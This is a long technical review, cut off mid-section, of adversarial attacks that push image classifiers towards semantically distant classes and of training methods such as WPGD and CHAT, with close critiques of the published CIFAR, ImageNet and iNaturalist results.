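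The pictures in this study are far from real photographs, and the models were not trained on where the boundary between a lion and a truck should lie in such pictures. The results therefore do not contradict the low rates of confusion between superclasses on CIFAR-10, which hold when an attack can change each picture only slightly. Reznik and colleagues also found no significant relationship between accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and agreement with people among the 17 models.

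## Attacks that aim at distant classes

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) warned in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers can produce uninteresting errors, such as labelling one breed of sled dog as another. They therefore used an attack that targets the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the unmodified image. For a well-trained network, this class usually has little in common with the true one, so the attack might cause a dog to be labelled as an airplane.

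An untargeted attack tends to stop at a near class because it favours labels that are already probable. A low rate of distant errors under such an attack may therefore only mean that the attack was not aimed at distant labels.

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* measured how much further away the least likely class is. The experiment searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that would produce each kind of error in an undefended network. The attacks succeeded on every picture. Colour values ran from 0 to 1.

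| Average size of the change | Any wrong label | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| Largest change to one colour value | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Number of pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

Reaching the least likely class required a change about 7 times as large in Euclidean length, but only 2.5 times as large in the usual infinity norm. A change of 0.01 is about 2.5/255, well below the usual cap of 8/255. This undefended network therefore had almost no directional robustness, even though an untargeted attack would mostly have found nearer labels.

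An attack aimed at a distant class can cause more errors than an untargeted one. Kurakin and colleagues tested both kinds on samples of 102 pictures with ε = 8 and the same number of steps. The network classified 26.5% correctly under the untargeted attack and none under the least-likely-class attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that an untargeted attack is easier in theory, but that targeting each of the other classes sometimes works better in practice. Many untargeted attacks lower the network's confidence in the true class, while targeted ones raise its confidence in another. The two kinds can therefore get stuck at different points, so the paper recommends trying both.

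However, these perturbations were less likely to survive being printed and photographed. When Kurakin and colleagues printed the attacked images and photographed them with a phone, 72.2% of the successful least-likely-class attacks at ε = 16 stopped working, compared with 40.4% of the untargeted ones.

### Random targets on ImageNet

Later researchers more often chose the target at random. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used random targets for 1,000 ImageNet pictures because a German shepherd labelled "Doberman" may not be a meaningful error. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes random targets as a common protocol for ImageNet. The paper reports the share of pictures that keep their correct label, regardless of the target, so its accuracy figures do not show whether the attacks caused pictures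 to be labelled as distant classes.

A weak defence can look strong under this protocol. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) trained a network to give similar scores to a picture and its attacked version. On ImageNet, it used only targeted attacks for training and testing, with random or least likely classes as targets. It reported 27.9% accuracy at ε = 16/255, compared with 3.9% for its version of ordinary adversarial training.

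Kannan and colleagues' attacks took at most ten steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran up to 1,000 steps with random targets on the published model. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack reached its target for 98.6% of the pictures. Kannan and colleagues replied that their figures came from different, unreleased models, so the two results may not describe the same network. Engstrom and colleagues also point out that resisting random targets is a weaker achievement than resisting untargeted attacks. Reaching one chosen label is harder for an attacker than reaching any wrong label.

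Testing with random targets also underestimates directional weakness. Most random targets are distant, but an attacker who accepts any distant label can choose the easiest one for each picture. Suppose there are 50 distant classes, and an attack can reach each of them for 5% of pictures, independently of the others. An attack aimed at one random distant class then succeeds on 5% of pictures, while an attacker who tries all 50 succeeds on 92%. The real gap is probably smaller, because a picture that is vulnerable to one target is likely to be vulnerable to others.

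### Trying every distant class

Ma and colleagues measured this difference on CIFAR-100 with their worst-case attack, which targets the classes outside the true class's coarse group one at a time until it succeeds. This can take up to 95 attacks per picture, so they used 1,000 test pictures instead of the full set. The results below are for 200 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

| Training | Still in the correct group, untargeted attack | No distant target reached, all tried |
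|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, untargeted attacks | 37.0% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, random distant targets | 40.8% | 21.0% |

The untargeted attack made the ordinary network mislabel almost every picture, but the network still placed a quarter of them in the correct group. The more thorough attack could move every picture out of its correct group.

The two adversarially trained networks also switched order, with the one trained on random distant targets looking better under the untargeted attack and worse under the thorough one. The difference of 3 points on 1,000 pictures is small, but it was in the same direction at 20, 50 and 100 steps. The comparison should use the thorough attack because it gives a tighter upper bound on robustness.

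Trying every class takes a lot of computation when there are a thousand of them. It takes less to rule out labels close to the true class and allow any other label. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the ImageNet labels into 11 groups based on WordNet and, in an untargeted attack, excludes the labels in the true class's group. *Superclass Adversarial Attack* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2022) compares 20 methods of forcing errors between superclasses, 19 of them new.

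### Near classes, far classes and parent nodes

Jeanneret and colleagues tested three attacks using iNaturalist's whole tree of species instead of one set of groups. In this tree, two species of the same genus are at distance 1, two of the same order at distance 3, and two from different kingdoms at distance 7.

All three attacks are PGD with a different loss. Let z(k) be the network's score for species k, y the true species, d the tree distance and h a height that the tester chooses.

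The Lower Hierarchical Attack, or LHA, uses only species within distance h:

L = −log[ exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(j)) ], summed over j with d(y, j) ≤ h

The Greater Hierarchical Attack, or GHA, uses the true species and those at distance h or more:

L = −log[ exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(j)) ], summed over j = y and all j with d(y, j) ≥ h

The Node-based Hierarchical Attack, or NHA, tries to change the whole category at height h. It gives each category n the highest score of any species in it, M(n), and then applies the usual loss to the categories:

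L = −log[ exp(M(n_y)) / Σ exp(M(n)) ], summed over all categories n at height h

where n_y is the category that contains the true species. The highest score is a shortcut, because the exact probability of a category would require adding up the probabilities of all its species.

GHA and NHA both aim at distant labels, but GHA can still cause a near error. In the earlier example, a picture of a cat has scores of 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and truck. GHA at height 2 leaves "dog" out of the loss, so it only pushes "truck" above "cat". If the score for "cat" falls to 0.5 and the score for "truck" rises to 0.4 while "dog" stays at 1, the classifier predicts "dog", which is a near error. NHA at height 1 uses the higher of the cat and dog scores for "carnivore", so it keeps pushing until "truck" is above both.

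### How severe the errors became

Jeanneret and colleagues found that ordinary PGD had almost no effect on average severity. Their baseline network's mistakes averaged 3.25 levels on unmodified pictures and under PGD with either 5 or 100 steps.

The average under attack includes every misclassified image, even those the network had already got wrong, which the attacks did not alter. Accuracy fell from 29.6% to 11.1% under 50 steps of PGD, so about 79% of the errors in that average were there before the attack.

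PGD caused many more errors, but they were about as severe as the network's ordinary ones. The two averages match, so the new errors must also have averaged about 3.25 levels from the truth. Ma and colleagues found something similar for an ordinary network on CIFAR-100, where 33.7% of the errors on unmodified pictures stayed within the correct group, compared with 36.8% under PGD.

Errors that a network already makes on unmodified pictures hide much of the effect of the distance-seeking attacks. The table gives results for another baseline network, trained and tested with a cap of 4/255 and without CHAT, the defence from the same paper. It classified 31.4% of unmodified pictures correctly, with an average mistake of 3.21. The last column can be calculated from the others, because the attacks changed only pictures that the network had classified correctly.

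| Attack | Accuracy left | Average mistake, all errors | Average mistake, new errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHA, height 1 | 14.6% | 2.98 | 2.0 |
| LHA, height 5 | 12.2% | 3.15 | 2.9 |
| PGD | 12.3% | 3.20 | 3.2 |
| GHA, height 3 | 15.1% | 3.33 | 3.8 |
| NHA, height 3 | 16.4% | 3.41 | 4.3 |
| NHA, height 6 | 23.1% | 3.36 | 4.6 |

Compared with PGD, NHA at height 3 raised the average severity of all errors by only 0.21 levels, but it raised that of new errors by about 1.2 levels. Jeanneret and colleagues report from their own comparison that NHA's new errors were 0.86 to 1.67 levels more severe than PGD's, depending on the height. NHA's errors were still closer to the correct species than random errors would be. Based on the published sizes of the biological groups, a randomly chosen wrong species would be roughly 5.6 levels away.

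NHA's errors were more severe, but there were fewer of them. PGD changed the labels of 19% of all test pictures to wrong ones, NHA at height 3 changed 15%, and NHA at height 6 changed 8%. Averaged over all the pictures, the new errors added 0.60 levels per picture for PGD, 0.65 for NHA at height 3 and 0.38 for NHA at height 6. A tester who looked only at total distance would therefore see little reason to use NHA, although it is much better at finding the pictures whose labels an attacker can change to a distant class.

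LHA had the opposite effect, causing milder errors. At heights 5 and 6 it also lowered accuracy slightly more than PGD did, by 0.05 and 0.09 percentage points, or about 20 and 40 of the 42,140 validation pictures. This surprised Jeanneret and colleagues because PGD can use every species that LHA can. They suggest that gradients from distant species are sometimes useless and hinder the search.

They also combined NHA at height 3 with AutoAttack, and this time attacked every picture the network had placed in the correct order (the biological rank), even if it had the species wrong. The average over all errors rose to 4.32, compared with 3.41 for NHA alone, while accuracy was nearly the same. Much of the increase probably came from the additional pictures. An attacker has no reason to skip a picture that the classifier gets only mildly wrong, since a cat already labelled "dog" can still be changed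 to "truck".

### Choosing targets with language models

The least likely class varies from image to image and may depend on the background or on other objects. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* proposes fixed targets instead, so that testers can attack different networks in the same way. Filus and Domańska (2024), in *Similarity-driven adversarial testing of neural networks*, had already taken targets from WordNet. That method requires matching each class to a WordNet entry by hand, and many distant classes have the same similarity score, so the choice among them is arbitrary.

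The newer method compares class names by the cosine between their embeddings. For each true class, the near target is the class with the highest cosine and the far target is the class with the lowest. A lookup table stores both targets for use with every picture and network.

The paper calls the near target the "best case" and the far target the "worst case", from the attacker's point of view. It compares embeddings from BERT and TinyLLAMA, which are text models, and from CLIP, with Wu-Palmer similarity in WordNet as the reference. The experiments ran five attacks on three undefended ImageNet networks, MobileNetV2, EfficientNetV2B0 and ResNet50V2. With CLIP choosing the targets, the success rates across the three networks were:

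| Attack | Near target reached | Far target reached |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| PGD with momentum | 94–100% | 80–100% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 26–47% | 1–9% |
| SPSA, which estimates gradients by sampling | 20–36% | 0–1% |
| Single gradient step | 12–27% | 0–1% |

PGD reached near and far targets almost equally often, so semantic distance gave these networks no protection against a strong attack. The weaker attacks alone would suggest that it did. The Carlini–Wagner result probably reflects how the experiment ran the attack more than any resistance in the networks, since the original 2016 attack reached the least likely class for every ImageNet picture tested. The single-step attack, when aimed at the far target, changed the label of 88% to 94% of the pictures but almost never reached that target, so it would look successful if only accuracy were measured.

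The far targets chosen with CLIP were the hardest to reach. Averaged over all attacks and networks, the success rate was 39%, compared with 44% for far targets chosen with WordNet. The paper interprets this as a sign that CLIP measures large distances better. That seems doubtful, because a class can be hard to reach without being especially distant in meaning. A defender also has more need to know about distant classes that are easier to reach. If the test uses only one far target per class, a network could pass it and still be vulnerable to attacks aimed at hundreds of other distant classes.

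### What a test of directional robustness needs

A classifier is directionally robust only if an attacker cannot make it output any of the distant labels, so testers should target all of them where possible. If distance on CIFAR-10 is defined by the split between animals and vehicles, this takes only four attacks for each animal picture and six for each vehicle picture. With a thousand classes, testers could start with NHA and then target the distant classes that the network ranks highest for each picture.

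The attacks also need enough steps. Testers should add steps until the results stop changing, and run the same attack on an undefended network as a check. If PGD can't reach distant labels on the undefended network, its failure on the defended one is weak evidence that the defence works.

The main result should be the share of all test pictures that end up with a distant label, including those the classifier had already mistaken for a similar class before the attack. It should be reported with the result of an untargeted attack, because a classifier that labels every attacked cat "dog" would make no distant errors on cats even though it got every attacked cat wrong.

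Finally, the test should cover several perturbation sizes. Changing a prediction to a distant class usually takes a larger perturbation than changing it to a near one, so a classifier may resist attacks that try to make it label a cat as a truck at 4/255 but fail at 8/255.

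## Adversarial training with a class-distance matrix

A defender can also train a classifier on attacks that aim at distant classes. Terzi and colleagues do this with Wasserstein projected gradient descent (WPGD), which is ordinary adversarial training except that the attack is designed to maximize the prediction's distance from the true class, according to a table of class distances. They published the work in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2020, four months after the preprint. Terzi's doctoral thesis, *Learning interpretable representations for classification, anomaly detection, human gesture and action recognition* (2019), describes the same experiments with a few more details.

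The method follows from their view that most of the accuracy lost through adversarial training is lost between similar classes. If the training attack pushes images of cats mostly towards trucks rather than dogs, the classifier might still tell cats from dogs while resisting attacks that make it mistake cats for trucks.

### Moving probability between classes

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are. One distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between classes, and each move counts as the amount moved times the distance between the two classes. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that any set of moves can achieve.

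The earlier picture of a cat had probabilities of 0.705 for cat, 0.259 for dog and 0.035 for truck. Let the distance between cats and dogs be 0.2, and the distance from either to trucks be 1. Suppose we want to turn this prediction into an even split between cat and dog, while keeping the sum of each probability moved times its distance as small as possible. The best plan moves about 0.205 from cat to dog and 0.035 from truck to dog, for a sum of 0.076. Moving the truck's share to cat instead, and more of the cat's share to dog, would give 0.083.

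Finding the cheapest plan exactly takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of classes, which is slow if training has to do it for every picture. But Terzi and colleagues point out that no search is necessary when the true label is certain. All the probability then has to end up on "cat", so there is only one possible plan, and it costs

0.705 × 0 + 0.259 × 0.2 + 0.035 × 1 = 0.087

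In general, the cost is

W = Σ c(y, k)^p · q(k), summed over all classes k

where c(y, k) is the distance from the true class y to class k, and q(k) is the predicted probability of class k. The exponent p controls how strongly the sum favours distant classes. Computing W takes about as long as computing the cross-entropy.

When p = 1, W is the average distance from the true class to a label drawn at random from the classifier's predicted probabilities. *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses the same sum as an expected cost, without transport theory. WPGD therefore takes its name and a motivation from the Wasserstein distance, but the calculation doesn't depend on it.

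Terzi and colleagues define the distance table as symmetric and positive semi-definite, with zeros on the diagonal. Only an all-zero table meets all three conditions, so this is presumably a slip. It doesn't affect the method, because the formula uses only the row for the true class. The table could even contain values that differ by direction, such as a higher value for mistaking a melanoma for a mole than for the reverse.

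### The entropy term

The loss that Terzi and colleagues use in the attack also has a term for the classifier's uncertainty:

L_W = Σ c(y, k)^p · q(k) − H(q) / (λ · ln K)

H(q) = −Σ q(k) · ln q(k)

H is the entropy of the prediction. It is 0 if the classifier assigns all the probability to one class and ln K if it assigns equal probability to all K classes, so dividing by ln K gives a number between 0 and 1. A larger constant λ makes the term weaker. The term comes from a method for quickly approximating the optimal transport plan. WPGD keeps it, even though WPGD has an exact formula and doesn't need the approximation.

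Since the attack maximises L_W, it favours confident predictions. When the classifier is already fairly confident in the right answer, the attack can backfire by first increasing that confidence. In the example, H divided by ln 3 is 0.65, so with p = 1 and λ = 1 the loss is 0.087 − 0.65, or about −0.56. The loss would rise to 0 if the classifier became certain that the picture showed a cat. With λ = 100, the loss starts at 0.08, so the same change would lower it.

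The problem also disappears if the distances are large enough. With distances of 4 and 20 instead of 0.2 and 1, the loss starts at about 1.1 even with λ = 1. Terzi and colleagues don't report the value of λ they used, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose one.

### The algorithm

For each batch of training pictures, WPGD does the following:

1. Run PGD on each picture within the usual cap, but choose each step to raise L_W instead of the cross-entropy.
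2. Compute the cross-entropy of the network's predictions on the attacked pictures, using their true labels.
3. Update the weights to lower that cross-entropy.

In symbols, the training problem is

min over θ of E[ L_CE(θ, x*) ], where x* maximises L_W(θ, x′) over all x′ within ε of x

The distances affect only which attacked pictures the network trains on. The weight update still uses the ordinary cross-entropy, which treats "dog" and "truck" alike. WPGD can therefore favour robustness against distant errors only by training the network on more pictures moved towards distant classes.

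PGD takes steps of a fixed size and uses only the sign of the gradient. If every distance in the row for cats doubled, the attack on cats would take the same steps, apart from the influence of the entropy term. So in cost-sensitive uses, WPGD can change which wrong labels the classifier resists for a given true class, but it can't give one true class more protection than another.

With only two classes, each input has just one wrong label, so the distance has no effect. A malware detector that chooses between "malicious" and "benign" would get ordinary adversarial training, whatever distances its designer entered. Terzi and colleagues present WPGD as a method for applications where some errors are worse than others, but it suits only those with at least three classes.

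Shen and colleagues instead add the expected cost to the training loss, so a larger cost produces a larger weight update. They set the cost to 10 for errors into or out of a class they want to protect and to 1 for all other errors.

*Rethinking Cost-sensitive Classification in Deep Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* also puts costs in the training loss, although its purpose is to prevent costly errors on ordinary pictures. It creates one attacked version of each picture for every class and weights the resulting losses by

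c(y, k)^τ / Σ c(i, j)^τ

The exponent τ works much like p, since a high value filters out the smaller costs. But for each picture, this method needs one attack per class, whereas WPGD needs only one in total.

The paper also gives a reason to combine penalties for particular errors with attacked pictures. A large network can classify its whole training set correctly, which leaves no errors to penalise. To test this, the researchers took a network with 100% training accuracy on handwritten digits and trained it further to avoid mistaking one particular digit for another, repeating this for all 90 ordered pairs. The error rates for the chosen pairs did not improve. Attacked pictures avoid this problem because the network still gets many of them wrong.

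### What the exponent does

At p = 0, every wrong class has the same cost of 1, and W becomes 1 − q(y). Ordinary PGD also lowers the probability of the true class, so the two attacks take the same steps without the entropy term. Terzi therefore labels the p = 0 results as PGD.

Raising p makes all but the most distant classes matter less:

| Distance | p = 0 | p = 1 | p = 2.5 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
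| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At p = 10, the dog at distance 0.2 contributes almost nothing to the sum. A class at 80% of the maximum distance keeps only about a tenth of its influence.

These numbers don't yet show what the attack will do, because it also depends on the probabilities. Leaving out the entropy term, the gradient of W gives the score of each class k a weight of

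q(k) · (c(y, k)^p − W)

A positive weight means that the attack tries to raise the score, and a negative one that it tries to lower it. For the picture of the cat, the weights in the first step are:

| Attack loss | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.295 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| W, p = 1 | −0.061 | 0.029 | 0.032 |
| W, p = 2.5 | −0.028 | −0.006 | 0.034 |
| W, p = 10 | −0.025 | −0.009 | 0.034 |

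Ordinary PGD puts about seven times as much weight on "dog" as on "truck". At p = 1, the weights are nearly equal, because the truck's greater distance roughly makes up for its lower probability. So a distance table with p = 1 doesn't necessarily turn the attack towards distant classes. Terzi and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between the directions given by the distances and those given by the gradients.

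When p is 2.5 or higher, the attack lowers the score for "dog", because probability on "dog" could be on "truck" instead. At p = 10, it treats "dog" almost exactly like a correct answer, and its steps are practically the same as those of a targeted attack towards "truck". With more classes, it would raise the scores of the most distant ones, especially those that were already probable.

A network trained at p = 10 therefore sees few images that an attack has pushed towards similar classes. One would expect it to resist distant errors but make near ones more easily.

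### The experiments

Terzi and colleagues tested WPGD on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet with wide residual networks, which are convolutional networks with many channels in each layer. Their main results are for versions with 16 and 28 layers. They ran the attack for 8 steps during training. For testing, they ran PGD for 20 steps from a random starting point, with ε = 4. They say all the WPGD experiments used WordNet distances.

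On CIFAR-10, the 16-layer network with ordinary training got 4.4% of unmodified pictures wrong and 100% of attacked ones. Standard adversarial training raised the first figure to 14.11% and lowered the second to 34.5%. The 28-layer network's error rates were 3.9% and 100% with ordinary training, and 13.9% and 31.25% with adversarial training.

The results for WPGD are below. S is the weighted robustness score, so lower is better.

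| Dataset | Layers | p | Adversarial error | S, relative to a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 0 | 34.53% | −0.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 1 | 34.62% | −0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 2.5 | 34.98% | −0.34 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 10 | 39.76% | −0.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | 28 | 0 | 31.24% | 0.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16 | 1 | 70.23% | −6.33 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16 | 2.5 | 73.61% | −12.45 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 16 | 10 | 92.62% | −55.17 |
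| Tiny ImageNet | 28 | 0 | 69.69% | −9.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 28 | 1 | 69.84% | −9.62 |

Within the 16-layer networks, S falls each time p rises. Terzi and colleagues conclude that the attacks reached more similar classes on average. (The thesis says "less similar" at this point, which must be a mistake because a lower S means less total distance.)

Training at p = 10 reduced accuracy on attacked pictures much more on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the network still classified about 60% of them correctly, so training against distant classes also gave it a good deal of protection against near ones. On Tiny ImageNet, it classified only 7.4% correctly. One possible reason is that Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes, many of which have close neighbours that an attack at p = 10 would not target. The p = 10 network has by far the best S on Tiny ImageNet, but few people would want to use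 it where attacks are likely.

WPGD is also supposed to preserve accuracy on unmodified pictures. Terzi and colleagues plot this accuracy instead of listing it in the table, and describe WPGD in the captions as "slightly better in terms of accuracy". For the 28-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, they list an error of 36.9% on unmodified pictures both with and without adversarial training. One of those two figures is probably a copying error, since adversarial training raised the 16-layer network's error from 37.7% to 55.3%.

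### How much the distance fell

The CIFAR-10 rows for p = 0 and p = 2.5 are the best evidence for WPGD. The networks have the same depth, and at p = 2.5 S is lower by 0.20 although the adversarial error is slightly higher. S depends on both the number of errors and their severity, so if both columns come from the same attack, the errors at p = 2.5 must be closer to the true class on average.

The same reasoning applies at p = 10. Extra errors can only add to the total distance, so a lower total means some distant errors became nearer or disappeared. The reasoning also holds if we don't know which network is the reference, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their order.

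It is much harder to say whether the improvement is large. Terzi and colleagues say the reference for each dataset is the network trained with PGD, and Terzi specifies the 28-layer version. That fits CIFAR-10, where this network scores 0.00, but the same kind of network scores −9.48 on Tiny ImageNet. The reference there must be something else.

The scale of the distances is also unclear. The colour scales in the thesis run up to about 20 for CIFAR-10 and 25 for Tiny ImageNet, but the distances may have been rescaled before the calculation. The published figures for CIFAR-10 are compatible with a maximum distance of either 1 or 20, and the relative size of a 0.20 drop in S depends on which is right. Suppose each row of the confusion matrix contains shares, so that the off-diagonal entries add up to about 3.45 at p = 0, and the average error is at half the maximum distance. S is then about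 1.7 if the maximum is 1, which makes the drop 12%, and about 35 if the maximum is 20, which makes it only 0.6%.

Network depth also affects S. With ordinary PGD training on CIFAR-10, S was 0.14 lower for the 16-layer network than for the 28-layer one, although the 16-layer network made more errors. Raising p from 0 to 1 lowered S by only 0.12. A reader comparing a shallow WPGD network with a deeper PGD network could easily mistake an effect of depth for an effect of the method.

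On Tiny ImageNet, p = 1 barely changed the 28-layer network's results: S fell from −9.48 to −9.62, and the error stayed almost the same. There is no row for the 16-layer network at p = 0. If that network is the missing reference, p = 1 lowered S by 6.33 at 16 layers but by only 0.14 at 28 layers, a difference that the method doesn't explain.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Terzi and colleagues report one value for each setting and no spread over repeated runs. In *Wasserstein Adversarial Regularization (WAR) on label noise*, Damodaran, Fatras and colleagues (2019) trained a related method three times on CIFAR-10, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.31 points with clean labels and 0.48 points with 20% wrong labels. For comparison, the error rates for p = 0, 1 and 2.5 on CIFAR-10 differ by at most 0.45 points, though the two settings are different. The steady fall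 in S over four values of p makes chance alone less likely, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a second set of runs.

Terzi and colleagues computed S with attacks that maximise WPGD's own loss, assuming that the attacker knows the distances. This is a better choice than plain PGD, which tends to stop at near classes. But they don't say which value of p the test attacks used, or whether the error rates come from the same attacks. If each network faced an attack with its own value of p, the rows of the table aren't directly comparable.

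Networks trained on this attack may also have learned to resist it specifically. Separate attacks targeting each distant class would be a more convincing test.

### Birds, airplanes and "visually meaningful" errors

Besides a lower S, Terzi and colleagues claim that imposing a distance on the classes, even an approximately correct one, "seems to help to obtain more visually meaningful errors". As evidence, they compare the adversarial confusion matrices of two 28-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one trained with PGD and the other with WPGD at p = 2.5. They used a stronger attack than in the table, with ε = 16. They report that the WPGD network was more robust than the PGD network between classes that look very different, but less robust between birds and airplanes.

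They count the second result in favour of their claim, presumably because birds and airplanes look alike, which makes the confusion understandable. But WordNet puts the two classes far apart, so an attack guided by WordNet should have pushed birds towards airplanes during training and made the network more robust to this error. WPGD had the opposite effect for this pair.

The result also conflicts with the evidence from S. The score uses WordNet distances, so every additional bird labelled "airplane" raises it. If a lower S is a sign of better errors, more confusion between birds and airplanes is a sign of worse ones. The two pieces of evidence can't both support the same claim unless S is replaced by a score based on appearance.

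One possible explanation is that the gradients favoured other distant classes, so the attack seldom moved birds towards airplanes. The difference may also be due to chance, since there is only one network of each kind. Or the training may have used different distances from those the text suggests. One caption in Terzi's thesis describes the CIFAR-10 distances as estimates of how far the pictures lie from the decision boundaries. By that measure birds and airplanes could well be close, and lower robustness between them would be what WPGD is designed to produce. However, the paper and the text of the thesis both state that all WPGD experiments used WordNet.

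Using the same distances for training and grading is a weakness here too. It is a reasonable way to check whether the training worked as intended, but it can't show that the errors make more sense to people, because a network's errors could become closer in WordNet without looking any more natural. Showing that would require distances that weren't used in training, such as people's ratings of how similar the classes look.

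A control network trained with the WordNet distances randomly reassigned among the classes would also help. If it had a similar S on the original distances, the improvement would have little to do with the meaning of the classes. The p = 0 network doesn't rule this out, because it differs from the others in two ways. It uses no distances, and its attack isn't concentrated on a few classes.

### A related method with the opposite costs

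Terzi and colleagues illustrate WPGD on an invented problem with three classes, where the costs for the three pairs are 10, 1 and 0.01. They write in the text that WPGD mostly preserves the boundaries between similar classes, which have low costs. But the illustration's caption has the reverse, with flatter boundaries for low-cost pairs and intact ones for high-cost pairs. The description in the text fits the algorithm better, because the attack concentrates on high-cost pairs and training therefore changes the network most in those directions.

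At about the same time, Damodaran and colleagues developed WAR, a method for training on data with many wrong labels. It also searches for a perturbation of limited size that maximises a Wasserstein distance between classes. They too want to smooth the classifier's boundaries in general but keep the complicated ones between similar classes. But their cost is e^(−m), where m is the distance between the class names in a word embedding, so similar classes get the high costs.

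This may be because WAR trains the network to lower the Wasserstein distance between its predictions for a picture and for the perturbed version, while WPGD compares the prediction with the true label and uses the Wasserstein distance only in the attack. Neither of the distributions in WAR puts all its probability on one class, so the simple formula for W doesn't apply and WAR has to use the slower approximation.

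With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, WAR reached 89.12% accuracy, compared with 85.26% for ordinary training. This is some evidence that class relations can be useful in adversarial methods, but the test images were not attacked, so we can infer little about directional robustness.

### Later uses

Other researchers seem to have cited WPGD more often than tested it. The University of Padova's record of the journal article by Terzi and colleagues lists 17 Scopus citations. Shen and colleagues describe WPGD as a way to handle unequal costs, unbalanced data and the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but do not include it among the four models they compare. No one appears to have published an independent replication of the CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet results.

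*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) is about attacks on a whole distribution of pictures rather than on each picture separately. Despite the similar name, it is not a later version of WPGD.

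## Other training experiments under attack

WPGD puts class distances into the attack used for training. Three other groups have used the relations between classes to change the order of learning, the targets of the training attack or the structure of the classifier. Their experiments also provide evidence on whether ordinary adversarial training already makes wrong predictions closer to the true class.

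### Coarse classes first

CHAT, short for Curriculum for Hierarchical Adversarial Training, teaches a network broad categories before narrow ones. Jeanneret and colleagues developed it on iNaturalist, whose tree runs from 3 kingdoms through 4 phyla, 9 classes, 34 orders, 57 families and 72 genera to 1,010 species. Each stage works as follows:

1. Train the whole network adversarially to recognize the categories at the current level.
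2. Replace the last layer with a larger one that has a list of weights for every category one level down.
3. Copy each parent's weights to all its children and start the next stage.

Right after the last copying step, all species in a genus get the same score on any picture. The network can already tell genera apart to some extent and now has to learn to tell apart the species within each one. Training moved down a level after 2%, 4%, 6%, 15%, 25% and 35% of the 200,000 steps, so the last 65% was on species.

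Jeanneret and colleagues used "free" adversarial training, which takes less compute because it updates the weights and the perturbation from the same gradient computation. It repeats each batch several times. The most informative comparison used the same cap (4/255), step size and number of repeats for every network. All were ResNet-18s, and the attack was 50 steps of PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Clean severity | Accuracy under PGD | Severity under PGD |
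|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species from the start | 29.64% | 3.25 | 11.07% | 3.25 |
| Coarse to fine, new last layer each time | 34.02% | 3.04 | 11.90% | 3.05 |
| CHAT | 34.11% | 2.98 | 12.15% | 3.01 |
| CHAT, evenly spaced stages | 26.39% | 2.97 | 10.52% | 3.04 |

Most of the gain came from learning the levels in order, and copying the weights added a little more. Evenly spaced stages also lowered severity, but they left less time for training on species and made the network less accurate than one trained on species from the start.

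CHAT's higher accuracy under attack seems to come from its higher clean accuracy. Of the pictures each network classified correctly before the attack, the CHAT network still classified 35.6% correctly after PGD, compared with 37.3% for the ordinary network. The reduction in severity also partly reflects errors made before the attack. Based on the table, the errors that PGD caused averaged about 3.10 levels with CHAT and 3.25 without it, a smaller difference than the 0.24 levels for all errors.

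In their main comparison, Jeanneret and colleagues tuned each method separately and kept the network with the best accuracy under PGD. CHAT used 8 repeats per batch and ordinary training used 6, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the curriculum. They report that CHAT improved accuracy by 1.85 percentage points and severity by 0.17 levels on average. Tuning affected accuracy, since the tuned ordinary network reached 12.33% under PGD, slightly above CHAT's accuracy in the fixed-setting test. But its severity was still 3.20, so tuning doesn't explain the difference in severity.

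CHAT also helped against AutoAttack combined with NHA, which is designed to make the classifier place a picture in the wrong biological order. Severity fell from 4.32 to 4.21 at a cap of 4/255, from 4.63 to 4.56 at 6/255 and from 4.92 to 4.76 at 8/255. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points. These gains are small, and the remaining errors average more than four levels from the truth.

Jeanneret and colleagues also found a benefit when they combined CHAT with TRADES, another adversarial training method, which penalizes differences between the network's predictions for a picture and for its attacked version. With the same attack settings at 4/255, severity under PGD fell from 3.34 to 3.08, and accuracy rose from 11.06% to 13.20%. They did not try a tree with the species shuffled, a test that would show how much of the gain depends on biological similarity and how much on learning in stages.

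### Attacks towards similar classes

Abreu and colleagues did nearly the opposite of WPGD. They attacked each training picture towards a similar class, picked at random from the five classes with the highest WordNet path similarity to the true one. They trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, using ten steps of PGD with a cap on the Euclidean length of the perturbation.

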